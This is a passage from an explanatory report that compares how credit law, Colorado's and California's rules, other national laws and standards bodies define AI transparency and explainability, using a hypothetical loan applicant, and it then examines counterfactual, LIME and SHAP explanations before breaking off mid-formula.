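| Total, with the 50 starting points | 32 | 40 | −8 | 55 | −23 |

The first method ranks the missed payment as the main reason and her debts second, and doesn't count her income as a reason. The second ranks her debts first, her income second and the missed payment last. A lender that used the second method and gave only two reasons would leave out the missed payment, although she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed it.

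The first method seems better because it compares Ana with people who barely got what she wanted. But a lender can choose either method, and it can avoid most of the problem by listing all three factors. The commentary sets no maximum number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Where the reasons must come from also depends on the loan officer's role in the decision. If Ana was refused on her score alone, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passed but the officer refused her after reading her file, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score was borderline and the officer made the decision, they must come from both.

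#### Facts about sources are not reasons

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to disclose when it relied on outside information, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB, neither disclosure satisfies the duty to give reasons for the refusal. If the lender refused Ana because her credit report showed unpaid debts, it has to tell her so.

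Ana would get both kinds of information after the decision, perhaps in the same letter, but the lender still can't substitute one for the other. The label "transparency" doesn't help to tell them apart, because the Federal Reserve's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* uses it more broadly than this report does, describing notices of reasons as "providing transparency to the credit underwriting process".

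#### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In 2022 it warned lenders that they couldn't use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest box on its sample form wasn't enough if the box didn't match the real reason. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

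The withdrawal didn't change the regulation. The commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it contains no exception for complicated models. A lender that can't find out why its model refused Ana can't meet that standard. But the withdrawal removed an explicit warning, and lenders may reasonably conclude that the bureau is less interested in enforcing the standard.

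### Notice without reasons in Colorado

Colorado's new law does nearly the opposite. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in seven areas, including lending, employment, housing and insurance. It covers automated systems whose output is a non-trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

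Before using such a system, the lender must give Ana a clear notice that it does so, with instructions for finding out more. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. If the lender refuses her, it has 30 days to provide:

- a plain description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
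- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a person reconsider the decision

The list doesn't include the reasons for the refusal. The lender could describe the system's role by writing that a model scored the application and an officer reviewed the score, which is true of every application. Ana would therefore get transparency before and after the decision, but no explanation of it.

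The legislature deliberately retreated from the 2024 law, which would have required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The law firm Davis Polk lists "detailed consumer disclosures" among the controversial elements that the legislature dropped.

The definition of human review still requires something close to reasons, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. If Ana asks for a review, someone at the lender has to be able to find out why she scored 32, but the statute doesn't require that person to tell her.

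#### The attempt to put reasons back

The legislature left the details of these disclosures to Colorado's attorney general, who had to adopt rules before 1 January, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August. The draft would have restored the missing duty.

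Under that draft, a company would have to state its principal reasons specifically, such as "credit score and length of employment", rather than just cite its internal policies. If a reason was a score, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. If a reason was an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class from their address, the company would have to identify the inference. A company that couldn't accurately explain its principal reasons would be breaking the law, whereas the OECD's 2024 wording excuses a company whenever an explanation isn't feasible.

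It is debatable whether a regulator can add this. The legislature wanted the rules to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information" about decisions, which supports the draft because Ana would hardly understand hers without the reasons. But the attorney general's power is to clarify and implement the listed disclosures, and reasons aren't among them. The second argument is strong because legislators saw the 2024 wording and left it out.

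Businesses objected to a revised draft in October on similar grounds. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that companies would have to name every source of data, which is more detail than the statute requires. The Chamber also opposed giving people their final scores on request, because someone could use the scores to reverse-engineer the model.

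The Department of Law has since adopted its rules, which expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so Ana couldn't sue under it herself. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law will usually have 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act.

### Ana's refusal in Denver

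Suppose Ana applies to a lender in February 2027. The lender scores her with the model, and an officer signs the refusal. The statute lets the lender satisfy both laws with the federal notice alone, as long as that notice also contains what Colorado requires.

| Where | What Ana reads | Which law requires it | Working sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link on the application page | "We use an automated system to help assess applications." | Colorado | Transparency |
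| Letter | "Our principal reasons were delinquent credit and your debts in relation to your income." | Federal credit law | Explainability |
| Letter | "An automated system scored your application, and a loan officer reviewed the score." | Colorado | Transparency |
| Letter | How to find out the system's name and its sources of data | Colorado | Transparency |
| Letter | How to correct her data and ask for a person to reconsider | Colorado | Transparency |

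Together, the two laws give a loan applicant most of the information she needs. She learns before applying that the lender uses a model, and afterwards which factors counted against her. She doesn't learn her score, the pass mark, or how close she came.

If she had applied for a job instead, federal credit law would not cover the decision. Under the statute alone, an employer could tell her that an automated ranking had played a part in her rejection without giving reasons. The August draft would also have entitled her to reasons, so the rules matter much more to job applicants than to borrowers.

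The Colorado entries also might not apply to a lender with a simple scorecard. Crenshaw asked the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because such tools exercise no discretion of their own. A scorecard that a lender wrote by hand, with a pass mark of 40, might qualify. The lender would then not have to disclose the kind of system it could most easily explain, although Ana would have just as much interest in knowing about it. Federal credit law would still require the lender to give its reasons.

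### California's notice and right of access

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also bind companies from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them with Colorado's, which require much less at both stages.

The company must give the pre-use notice no later than when it collects the data it plans to process. The notice must describe which kinds of personal data influence the result, what sort of result the system produces, how the company uses that result, and what part a human plays. It must also tell people about their rights to opt out and to obtain information, and what happens if they opt out.

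After the decision, a person can use a right of access to learn how the system processed her information to generate its output. The company must tell her the parameters, the specific output, and how it used that output to reach the outcome. This is close to an explanation in the working sense, but the rules treat it as access to information, and the company must provide it only if she asks.

But the rules cover far fewer decisions than Colorado's law. They apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. A company is exempt if someone who knows how to interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Small companies are also exempt. Colorado's law has no minimum company size, and it applies to a tool that merely assists a decision if the tool's output makes a real difference.

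If a loan officer conscientiously reviewed Ana's application, the California rules would therefore not cover the refusal, just as such a review could defeat her GDPR right. The rules would probably not apply anyway, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. They are more useful to someone an employer rejects automatically.

### Facts for the clinician

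Hospitals are largely exempt from the new duties the Colorado General Assembly created, but they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. They can combine this notice with other paperwork. A federal rule on health-record software directs more detailed information to clinicians rather than to patients.

Under this rule, known as HTI-1, developers that want federal certification for their software have had to meet new decision-support requirements since January 2025. If a developer supplies a predictive tool, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, clinicians must be able to look up 31 facts about it. These include its purpose, its inputs, uses to avoid, its test results, and how the developer checked it for fairness.

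The rule's title refers to "algorithm transparency", which fits the working definition of transparency because the facts disclosed are the same for every patient. A doctor can learn from them that the tool performs poorly on children, for example, but not why it flagged a particular patient. The rule gives patients no right to see this information.

In December 2025 the federal health-IT office proposed removing these requirements as part of a deregulatory package. Without them, developers could still publish the facts voluntarily, but doctors could not count on finding the same information for every tool.

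### The UK, South Korea and Canada

#### The UK

The UK's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" isn't law, but its data protection rules are. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK GDPR's article on automated decisions. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement in many more situations, as long as they provide safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

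One safeguard requires the company to give the person "information about decisions" of this kind that it has taken about her. The others let her comment on the decision, contest it, and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't specify whether the information must include reasons, so a lender could argue that it only has to tell Ana that it made an automated decision. She could reply that she can't sensibly contest a decision without knowing its basis, as the EU's Court of Justice reasoned in 2025.

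The UK also kept the duties to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, both when a company collects data and when someone asks for access. British courts may consider the EU judgment when interpreting these words, but they don't have to follow it.

#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, separates the duties more clearly. Its article on transparency requires companies to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and to label generated content. High-impact AI includes systems for hiring and loan decisions.

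A different article covers explanation. It requires companies that provide high-impact AI to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them, and the data used to train it, as far as this is technically possible. Under the Act's general principles, people significantly affected by AI should also be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria.

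In the Act, "transparency" means notice and labelling, much as in the working sense. The duty to explain is weaker than it looks, because it has a feasibility condition like the OECD's and requires only a plan, which doesn't oblige anyone to answer Ana. If her lender buys its credit model from another company, the lender is arguably the user and Ana only an affected person, so the advance notice might go to the lender. Korea's data protection law could help her more, as it has let people request an explanation of fully automated decisions since March 2024.

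#### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is not a statute, has bound most federal departments since 2019. It would cover a decision on a work permit or a benefit, but it doesn't apply to private lenders.

The Directive covers both notice and explanation under the heading "Transparency". Before a decision, a department must tell people that an automated system will make or help make it. Afterwards, the department must give them a meaningful explanation of how and why it reached the decision. The details depend on which of four impact levels the system falls into.

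The Directive also gives "explanation" a wide meaning. An explanation should cover the principal factors behind the decision, the system's role and the data that went into it. Ana would already know some of this from the notice.

### What each law requires

| Law | Before or during use | After the decision | Reasons for one decision? | Name of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Nothing | Principal reasons, to the applicant | Yes | Statement of specific reasons |
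| Colorado, statute alone | Notice of use, to the consumer | The system's role, its data and the consumer's rights | No | Notice; adverse outcome disclosure |
| California | Detailed notice, to the consumer | How the system reached its output, on request | Largely | Pre-use notice; right to access |
| US health-IT rule | 31 facts about the tool, to the clinician | Nothing further | No | Algorithm transparency |
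| UK | Logic of automated decisions, to the person | Information about the decision; logic, on request | Unclear | Safeguards; right of access |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Notice of use, to the user | Explanation under the company's plan, where feasible | Partly | Transparency; operators' responsibilities |
| Canada, federal departments | Notice, to the person | How and why the department decided | Yes | Transparency, for both |

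Canada and California separate notice from explanation most clearly by timing, because each requires different information before a decision than after it. Without that difference in content, timing does little to separate the two duties. In Colorado, a hospital that uses AI to decide who gets financial help may describe the system's role and the types of information it relied on either in advance or within 30 days of a refusal. The hospital can choose either time because neither disclosure has to include the reasons for the decision.

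In the UK, a single phrase about the logic of a decision covers notice and perhaps explanation too. Colorado's statute and the American health-IT rule require notice but no reasons. South Korea is harder to classify because its duty to give notice is firm, but its duty to explain applies only where feasible.

American credit law is the only one of the seven that requires reasons but not notice. It is also the only one that applies regardless of how the lender made the decision, so Ana only has to show that the lender refused her. In California and the UK, she might first have to argue about whether a human did enough work on her file. In Colorado, she might have to argue about whether the model's output made a difference.

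## Do standards and other frameworks use the two labels in the same way?

No. Standards and international principles use the word "explainability" often, unlike most laws, but its meaning varies from one text to another. This matters when a company writes its AI policy using one text's terms and then has to show a customer or regulator that the policy satisfies another.

Most of the texts keep transparency and explainability separate, join them in one principle, make explainability part of transparency, or add a third term such as interpretability.

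### Two separate properties

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC distinguish the two terms most sharply. Their basic AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, covers explainability and transparency in separate clauses of its chapter on trustworthiness (Slovenian edition, SIST, 2023). It defines transparency as the property that appropriate information about a system is "made available to relevant stakeholders", and explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

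Explainability and transparency now also have separate ISO/IEC documents. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. A standard on transparency followed in November, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

TS 6254 defines explainability as the property that enables a given audience "to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour", and expressly excludes transparency from this concept. It doesn't distinguish explainability from interpretability, though, so that companies have one umbrella term when they face legal requirements "labelled one way or another". The specification acknowledges that terminology in the field is inconsistent.

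The separation is clear for Ana's refusal letter, because TS 6254 calls an account of a single prediction a "local" explanation and the transparency standard has no heading for one. It is less clear for the printed scorecard, which is both transparency information and an explanation. The transparency standard covers a model's internal functioning, including its algorithm and the features it extracts from the data, and TS 6254 counts a list of the rules or features that determine a model's outputs as a "global" explanation.

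ISO and IEC are also inconsistent about what transparency requires. The vocabulary describes information as "made available", TS 6254 describes it as "communicated", and the introduction to the transparency standard refers to stakeholders who "receive" it. If Ana's lender put its error rate on a web page that no applicant visits, the information would be "made available", but applicants would hardly "receive" it.

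The transparency standard covers far more than a loan applicant would expect, including labour practices, environmental effects, and who funded a dataset. But it lists items to consider and sets no minimum, so a company can leave out proprietary code or any item it decides would do more harm than good to disclose.

Two Singaporean frameworks treat the labels differently. AI Verify, a testing framework, has separate principles for informing the people a system affects and for understanding how a model reaches its decisions. The older *Model AI Governance Framework*, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe as detailed but nonbinding, combines the two with fairness in a single principle that decision-making should be "explainable, transparent and fair". A lender that explained every refusal but hid its use of AI would meet one of AI Verify's two principles and fail the other, while it would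 partly meet the older framework's single principle.

### One joint principle

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) combines the two words in one principle, as the OECD does, but defines each separately. Transparency means giving "appropriate information to the respective addressees", and explainability means "making intelligible" the outcomes of AI systems.

UNESCO's definitions of transparency and explainability overlap. Transparency can include insight into the factors behind a specific decision, which is what Ana wants from her letter. Explainability also covers how each algorithmic building block works, which the lender could describe before she applied. Under the principle, Ana should still get both kinds of information, because people should know when AI informs a decision and be able to learn the reasons for one that affects their rights.

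The UK's principle of "appropriate transparency and explainability" is less clear about explainability. The government's 2024 guidance suggests that regulators encourage companies to tell end users when an AI system affects them, what it is for, how it makes decisions, and how its outputs may be used. A company could give every user the same information on these points. The guidance also says that end users should have enough information to enforce their rights, which might include the reasons for an individual decision, but it doesn't list such reasons among its suggested measures.

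The main danger of a joint principle is that a regulator could ask lenders only for a good general notice and reasonably report that it had implemented both transparency and explainability. Because the principles are voluntary, the regulator could also ask lenders for nothing.

The guidance lists ISO's two documents, which were still drafts at the time, as standards that could help with the joint principle. It also lists the engineering standard IEEE 7001 and notes that this one distinguishes between transparency and explainability. Regulators who start from the joint principle therefore have to separate the two terms when they use the standards.

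### Explainability inside transparency

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight", including ways to identify AI-generated content. The treaty's articles don't mention explainability. Its explanatory report describes transparency as "openness and clarity" in how people govern AI systems and names explainability and interpretability as two aspects of it.

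The articles on remedies and safeguards cover much of what Ana needs. People should be told when they are interacting with an AI system. When a system can significantly affect human rights, they should also get enough information to contest decisions it made or substantially informed. A state could therefore meet its duties to her without using the word "explainability".

The medical-device principles from the American, Canadian and British regulators have the same structure. Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about a device is "clearly communicated to relevant audiences". Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain the device's logic in a way people can understand. A manufacturer could still be transparent about a device's purpose and performance even if nobody can explain its logic.

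IEEE 7001 treats explanation as a more advanced form of transparency. It grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, such as users, accident investigators and the general public. For users, a low level requires little more than documentation. A higher level requires a function that explains what the system has just done, and the next level requires one that answers questions about what the system would do in other situations.

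The standard defines explainability separately, as how readily people can understand the information they get. This differs from the working distinction, because even an error rate can be easy or hard to understand. Kirat and colleagues similarly hold that a company can satisfy transparency by making raw information accessible, whereas explainability seems to require making it understandable. They note that lawyers usually connect publishing source code with transparency rather than explainability, because few laypeople can read it.

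IEEE also has a separate standard for explainable AI, number 2894. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI auditors, lists this standard as advisory, but lists the transparency standard as one against which an auditor can assess conformity. A company that wants a certificate therefore has more reason to work on transparency.

Several academic papers, like the EU's expert group and the AI Act's recital, treat explainability as part of transparency. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) includes both explainability and interpretability in transparency, and argues that transparency contributes to traceability, auditability and finally accountability. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the AI Act, also describes explainability and interpretability as the two dimensions of transparency.

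*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* defines a system as explainable if at least experts in the relevant field can understand its reasons, but as transparent only if people without technical training can understand its decision processes. Nesting the definitions this way can produce odd results. If the lender's credit analysts could follow the reasons for Ana's refusal and she couldn't, the model would be explainable but not transparent.

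### What, how and why

The US standards agency, NIST, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), one of its chapters, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "accountable and transparent" and another is "explainable and interpretable", so transparency and explainability are separate, but each has a partner. (NIST had already listed transparency apart from the other two terms in 2021.)

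In this framework, transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. Explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms" underlying the system's operation. Interpretability is the meaning of the system's output in the context of its purpose, which is very different from the working definition, under which a model is interpretable if a person can follow it directly.

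NIST adds that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why". For Ana, the answers might be:

- **What:** the model gave her 32 points and recommended a refusal.
- **How:** it started from 50, added 32 for her income, and took off 10 for the missed payment and 40 for her debts.
- **Why:** she has high debts for her income and has missed a payment, which the lender treats as signs that she might not repay.

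The last two answers are hard to tell apart. The points are as good a reason for the refusal as the sentence about repayment, and arguably better, since Ana can check them. NIST suggests a clearer division in its advice on managing risk. It recommends addressing a lack of explainability by describing how a system functions, and problems of interpretability by describing why the system made "a particular prediction or recommendation". On that reading, what NIST calls interpretability is much closer to explainability in the working sense, and a NIST "explanation" might be a general description of the system.

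The Council of Europe's explanatory report gives "explainability" and "interpretability" nearly the opposite meanings. It defines explainability as the capacity to give understandable explanations of *why* a system produced its output, as far as technically feasible, and interpretability as the ability to understand *how* the system makes its predictions or decisions. So an American and a European official could both ask Ana's lender for "explainability" and expect different documents.

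NIST is the outlier because it doesn't connect explainability with "why", while ISO's vocabulary and British guidance on explaining decisions both do. NIST is revising its framework, so its definitions may change.

### The British guidance that fits no pattern

The Alan Turing Institute and the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), jointly published guidance on making AI decisions explainable. The first of the guidance's four principles, listed in the ICO's *The principles to follow*, is "be transparent", which means making people aware of an AI-enabled decision in advance and then explaining it to them truthfully and meaningfully.

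Transparency is therefore a means of making decisions explainable, and explaining decisions is part of transparency. Because each concept includes the other, this usage fits none of the four patterns.

The guidance divides its six types of explanation among the principles. The reasons for a decision, which the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* calls the rationale explanation, come under being transparent, as does information about the training data. Information about who is responsible comes under being accountable, and accuracy comes under reflecting on impacts. The reasons for Ana's refusal therefore count as transparency but the lender's error rate doesn't, which is the reverse of the working definitions.

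The vocabulary is confusing, but the advice is quite good, because a lender that followed all four principles would give Ana almost everything she needs. If a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the ICO also wants the lender to explain how and why that person reached their judgement. Course material from the Alan Turing Institute adds that an explanation should be "socially meaningful" to the people affected.

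### The definitions side by side

| Text | Transparency | Explainability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, 12792 and TS 6254 | Appropriate information "made available" or "communicated" | Audience can "comprehend the reasons" for behaviour | Separate |
| Singapore, AI Verify | Information for the people affected | Understanding how a model reaches decisions | Separate |
| Singapore, Model Framework | Part of "explainable, transparent and fair" | Part of the same phrase | Joint, with fairness added |
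| UNESCO | "Appropriate information" for each audience | "Making intelligible" the outcome | Joint |
| UK principle | "Communication of appropriate information" | People can "access, interpret and understand" decision-making | Joint |
| Council of Europe | "Openness and clarity" | Understandable account of why | Explainability inside transparency, with interpretability added |
| Medical-device regulators | Information "clearly communicated" | How far someone can explain the logic | Explainability inside transparency |
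| IEEE 7001 | Honest, meaningful information about causes of behaviour | How readily people understand the information | Mostly explainability inside transparency |
| NIST | Information "available" to people | "Representation of the mechanisms" | Separate, with interpretability added |
| ICO and Turing Institute | Telling people about AI decisions and explaining them | The aim of all four principles | None |

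Definitions of transparency are fairly similar. Most involve giving appropriate information to the right people, and they differ mainly in whether that information includes the reasons for a decision. Definitions of explainability vary more. The word can refer to how a model works in general, the reasons for one output, or how clearly a document is written.

None of these definitions depends on whether the information comes before or after the decision. The ICO advises organisations to tell people about AI decisions in advance, but as good practice. EASA's definition for aviation comes closest to including timing.

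### Moving one policy into other terms

Suppose Ana's lender has an AI policy with two headings. Under "Transparency" it promises to:

1. tell every applicant that a model assesses applications
2. publish which data raise or lower the score
3. publish the model's error rates
4. state whom to contact to challenge a refusal

Under "Explainability" it promises to:

5. give each refused applicant the reasons for her score
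6. tell her what the loan officer contributed to the decision

An American investor then asks the lender to adopt NIST's terms, and a European customer asks for ISO's. The table shows where each duty belongs.

| Duty | Lender's heading | NIST | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice of the model | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| 2. General workings | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
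| 3. Error rates | Transparency | Transparency; also validity and reliability | Transparency |
| 4. Contact for challenges | Transparency | Accountability | No clear place |
| 5. Reasons for the score | Explainability | Interpretability | Explainability |
| 6. Loan officer's part | Explainability | Transparency | Organisational transparency |

#### Into NIST's terms

If the lender adopted NIST's terms the easiest way, by keeping its two headings and replacing the text below them with NIST's definitions, "Explainability" would no longer include either of its current duties. Under NIST's definitions, the reasons for Ana's score belong to interpretability, for which the policy has no heading. The loan officer's part belongs to transparency, which includes how and when people made decisions about the system or its use, and who made them.

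Under NIST's framework, the general description of the model would count toward both transparency and explainability. NIST includes a model's structure in transparency, and it treats a description of how the model functions as the remedy for a lack of explainability. The lender could publish one page about its scorecard, report that it had satisfied both principles, and still refuse Ana without giving reasons.

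If it sent her the breakdown of points, that could count as an answer to "how", and some of the fifth duty would then stay under explainability. But a letter that named only her debts and the missed payment would be harder to fit there.

The notice also becomes weaker. The lender promised to *tell* applicants about the model, but NIST's definition only covers how far information is *available* to them. The duty to name a contact would disappear too, unless the lender copied the full pair "accountable and transparent". Copying NIST's full pairs would avoid most of the losses, because "explainable and interpretable" would restore the reasons for Ana's score.

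#### Into ISO's terms

The reasons still fall under "Explainability" in ISO's terms, so the translation looks safer. The general workings would again count twice, as both model-level transparency information and a global explanation. The definition of transparency doesn't list the contact details among its examples, though the standard's heading on consumer needs might cover them.

TS 6254 defines a "decision" as something the AI system produces, so a promise to "explain every decision" would cover the model's recommendation but not the loan officer's judgement. The lender could put the duty to explain that judgement under what CEN-CENELEC calls organisational transparency, which concerns how an organisation communicates its own activities and decisions, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

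The larger problem is that an explanation in TS 6254 can give either of two kinds of reason, a rationale or a justification. A rationale for one decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing the decision, even if it played no part in how the system chose.

The lender could therefore write to Ana that debts of 40% of income are enough to justify refusing a loan, and many lenders might agree. But with the same debts and no missed payment, she would have scored 42 points on the lender's own scorecard and received the loan. The letter would be an explanation in ISO's sense, even though it would leave out the missed payment that changed the outcome.

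ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for an end user may put what the user can understand and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Ana can pay off debts but can't undo a missed payment, so a well-meaning lender might mention only the debts. This could be good financial advice, but it wouldn't satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, which requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", or American credit law, which requires the lender to give the factors it actually considered or scored. If the lender adopts ISO's vocabulary, it should promise a "rationale", not just an "explanation".

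### Scoring the two separately

The terms also affect how researchers compare countries. Prabhakar and colleagues propose 25 criteria for evaluating national AI policy, including "Transparency & Explainability". They distinguish the two much as the working definitions do, so evaluators separately score transparency requirements, explainability methods, and interpretability for non-experts from 1 to 5.

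The framework then averages the three scores. Suppose one country requires excellent documentation and no explanations, and scores 5, 1 and 1. Another requires no documentation but has partial rules on the other two, and scores 1, 3 and 3. Both get 2.33 for the criterion, though Ana would be much better off in the second country.

The overall score hides the difference even more. The criterion has a quarter of the weight in its category, and the category has a fifth of the total, so each of the three scores contributes

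1/5 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/60

of the result. A country that went from no rules on explainability methods to comprehensive ones, a rise from 1 to 5, would gain only 4/60, or about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the more detailed scores, which is clearly necessary here.

Even those scores don't completely separate the two terms. The highest mark for transparency requires documentation of "decision-making logic", which could also help with explanations. The explainability score measures whether a policy encourages or requires explanation *methods*, so a country could earn a high mark by recommending several techniques to developers without giving anyone a right to reasons for a decision. The paper proposing the framework doesn't apply it to any country's complete set of policies, so it is unclear how often this would matter.

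### Attempts to reconcile the vocabularies

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a single taxonomy for NIST's framework, the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Anyone merging these frameworks has to choose which label covers the reasons for a decision, because they are part of transparency in the Act's recital, explainability in ISO's vocabulary, and interpretability in NIST's framework.

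*AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, which misreported Lipton's terms, also took its definition of explainability from a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim, but that paper was defining interpretability. The mistake is easy to make, since *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* treats the two words as synonyms and notes that data scientists prefer one and policymakers the other.

Defining explainability with parameters is a more promising approach than looking for one fixed meaning. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, reports that the lack of a definitive, operational definition is a major obstacle to standards. It cites a proposal for a definition with parameters, which would help engineers specify and measure what they need. The parameters could include who has to understand what, and for what purpose. The lender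 would then promise that a refused applicant can understand which of her figures lowered her score, and by how much, well enough to dispute them. That promise would mean the same thing whether it appeared under NIST's headings, ISO's headings or no heading.

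## Can current methods give a true account of how a system reached its output?

Current methods can give a true account of how a simple model reached its output, because anyone can redo the calculation. For a complex model, they can produce true statements about its behaviour, but they generally can't establish which feature was the main reason for an output. Which feature is identified depends on choices that the model doesn't determine, and the organisation giving the explanation usually makes those choices.

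Three methods are in common use. Counterfactual explanations, which the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit profiles, state what would have changed the decision. LIME and SHAP, both feature attribution methods, give each feature a share of the output. All three can work on almost any model because they mainly require giving it inputs and observing its outputs.

It is easiest to judge them on a model that hides nothing. Suppose Ana's lender replaces its scorecard with this formula:

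z = −0.2 + 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt percentage

The lender approves anyone whose z is above 0. Ana has an income of 32,000 euros, one missed payment and debts of 40%, so her result is

z = −0.2 + 1.6 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.6.

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts Ana's score of −0.6 into a probability of about 0.35 that she will repay. This is logistic regression, the method FICO used. Everyone can see how the model got to −0.6, so if two explanations of Ana's refusal disagree, the model's complexity can't be the cause.

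### Counterfactual explanations

Any one of these changes would have got Ana the loan:

- no missed payment, which would have given her a z of 0.2
- an income above 44,000 euros, with debts still at 40% of it
- debts below 20% of her income

The method's great advantage is that the lender can check each statement by running the model again. But the lender now has three true statements and may want to send her only one.

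Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose searching for the smallest change. Their method looks for an altered applicant x′ who minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f is the model, y′ is the output she wanted, and d measures the distance between the real and altered applicants. The first term penalises altered applicants who don't get that output, and the second penalises large changes. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

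The result depends heavily on d, the measure of how far apart two people's features are. One proposal is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, and add up the results. This fails for Ana's lender if its applicants average 0.25 missed payments. At least three quarters of them would then have none, so the median absolute deviation would be zero and the lender would have to divide by zero.

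The lender therefore has to pick some other scale for missed payments. Suppose incomes typically deviate by 10,000 euros and debts by 8 percentage points. The change in income is then 1.2 units and the change in debt is 2.5. The lender will tell Ana about the missed payment if it counts one as one unit, but about her income if it counts one as two.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found a similar effect with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They searched for changes to one Black student's data that would have given her an average prediction. With a plain distance measure, the search raised her earlier grade average from 3.3 to 5.3, which is outside the expected range, and barely changed her exam score. After they adjusted the measure for how much each feature varies, the search barely changed her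 grades and raised her exam score from 28 to 33.4. Both results also changed her race to white, which exposed a bias in the model.

A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the output depends on race, but race may also have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Ana's lender could truthfully tell her about the missed payment even if her postcode also lowered her score.

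### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For Ana it could work like this:

1. Create thousands of altered copies of her application, with slightly different figures.
2. Run the lender's model f on each copy u.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from Ana's real application x: π(u) = exp(−D(x, u)² / σ²).
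4. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that minimises the total of π(u) × (f(u) − g(u))² over all the copies.
5. Report the weights in g as the explanation.

If the lender ran LIME on Ana's z, the result would be the formula's own weights, because the formula is already a weighted sum. These weights would be perfectly accurate, but they would be the same for every applicant. To find out what they meant for Ana, someone would still have to decide whom to compare her with.

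With a more complicated model, the result also depends on σ, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A narrow neighbourhood might show that more income helps Ana, while a wide one might show that it hardly matters. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if a model is highly irregular even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well g fits and showing the user that measurement.

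LIME can still reveal real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so a developer who saw the explanation would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

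### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The lender starts with a reference applicant and replaces that person's features with Ana's, one at a time. It records how much the output changes at each step, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each feature. The share of feature i is

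φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

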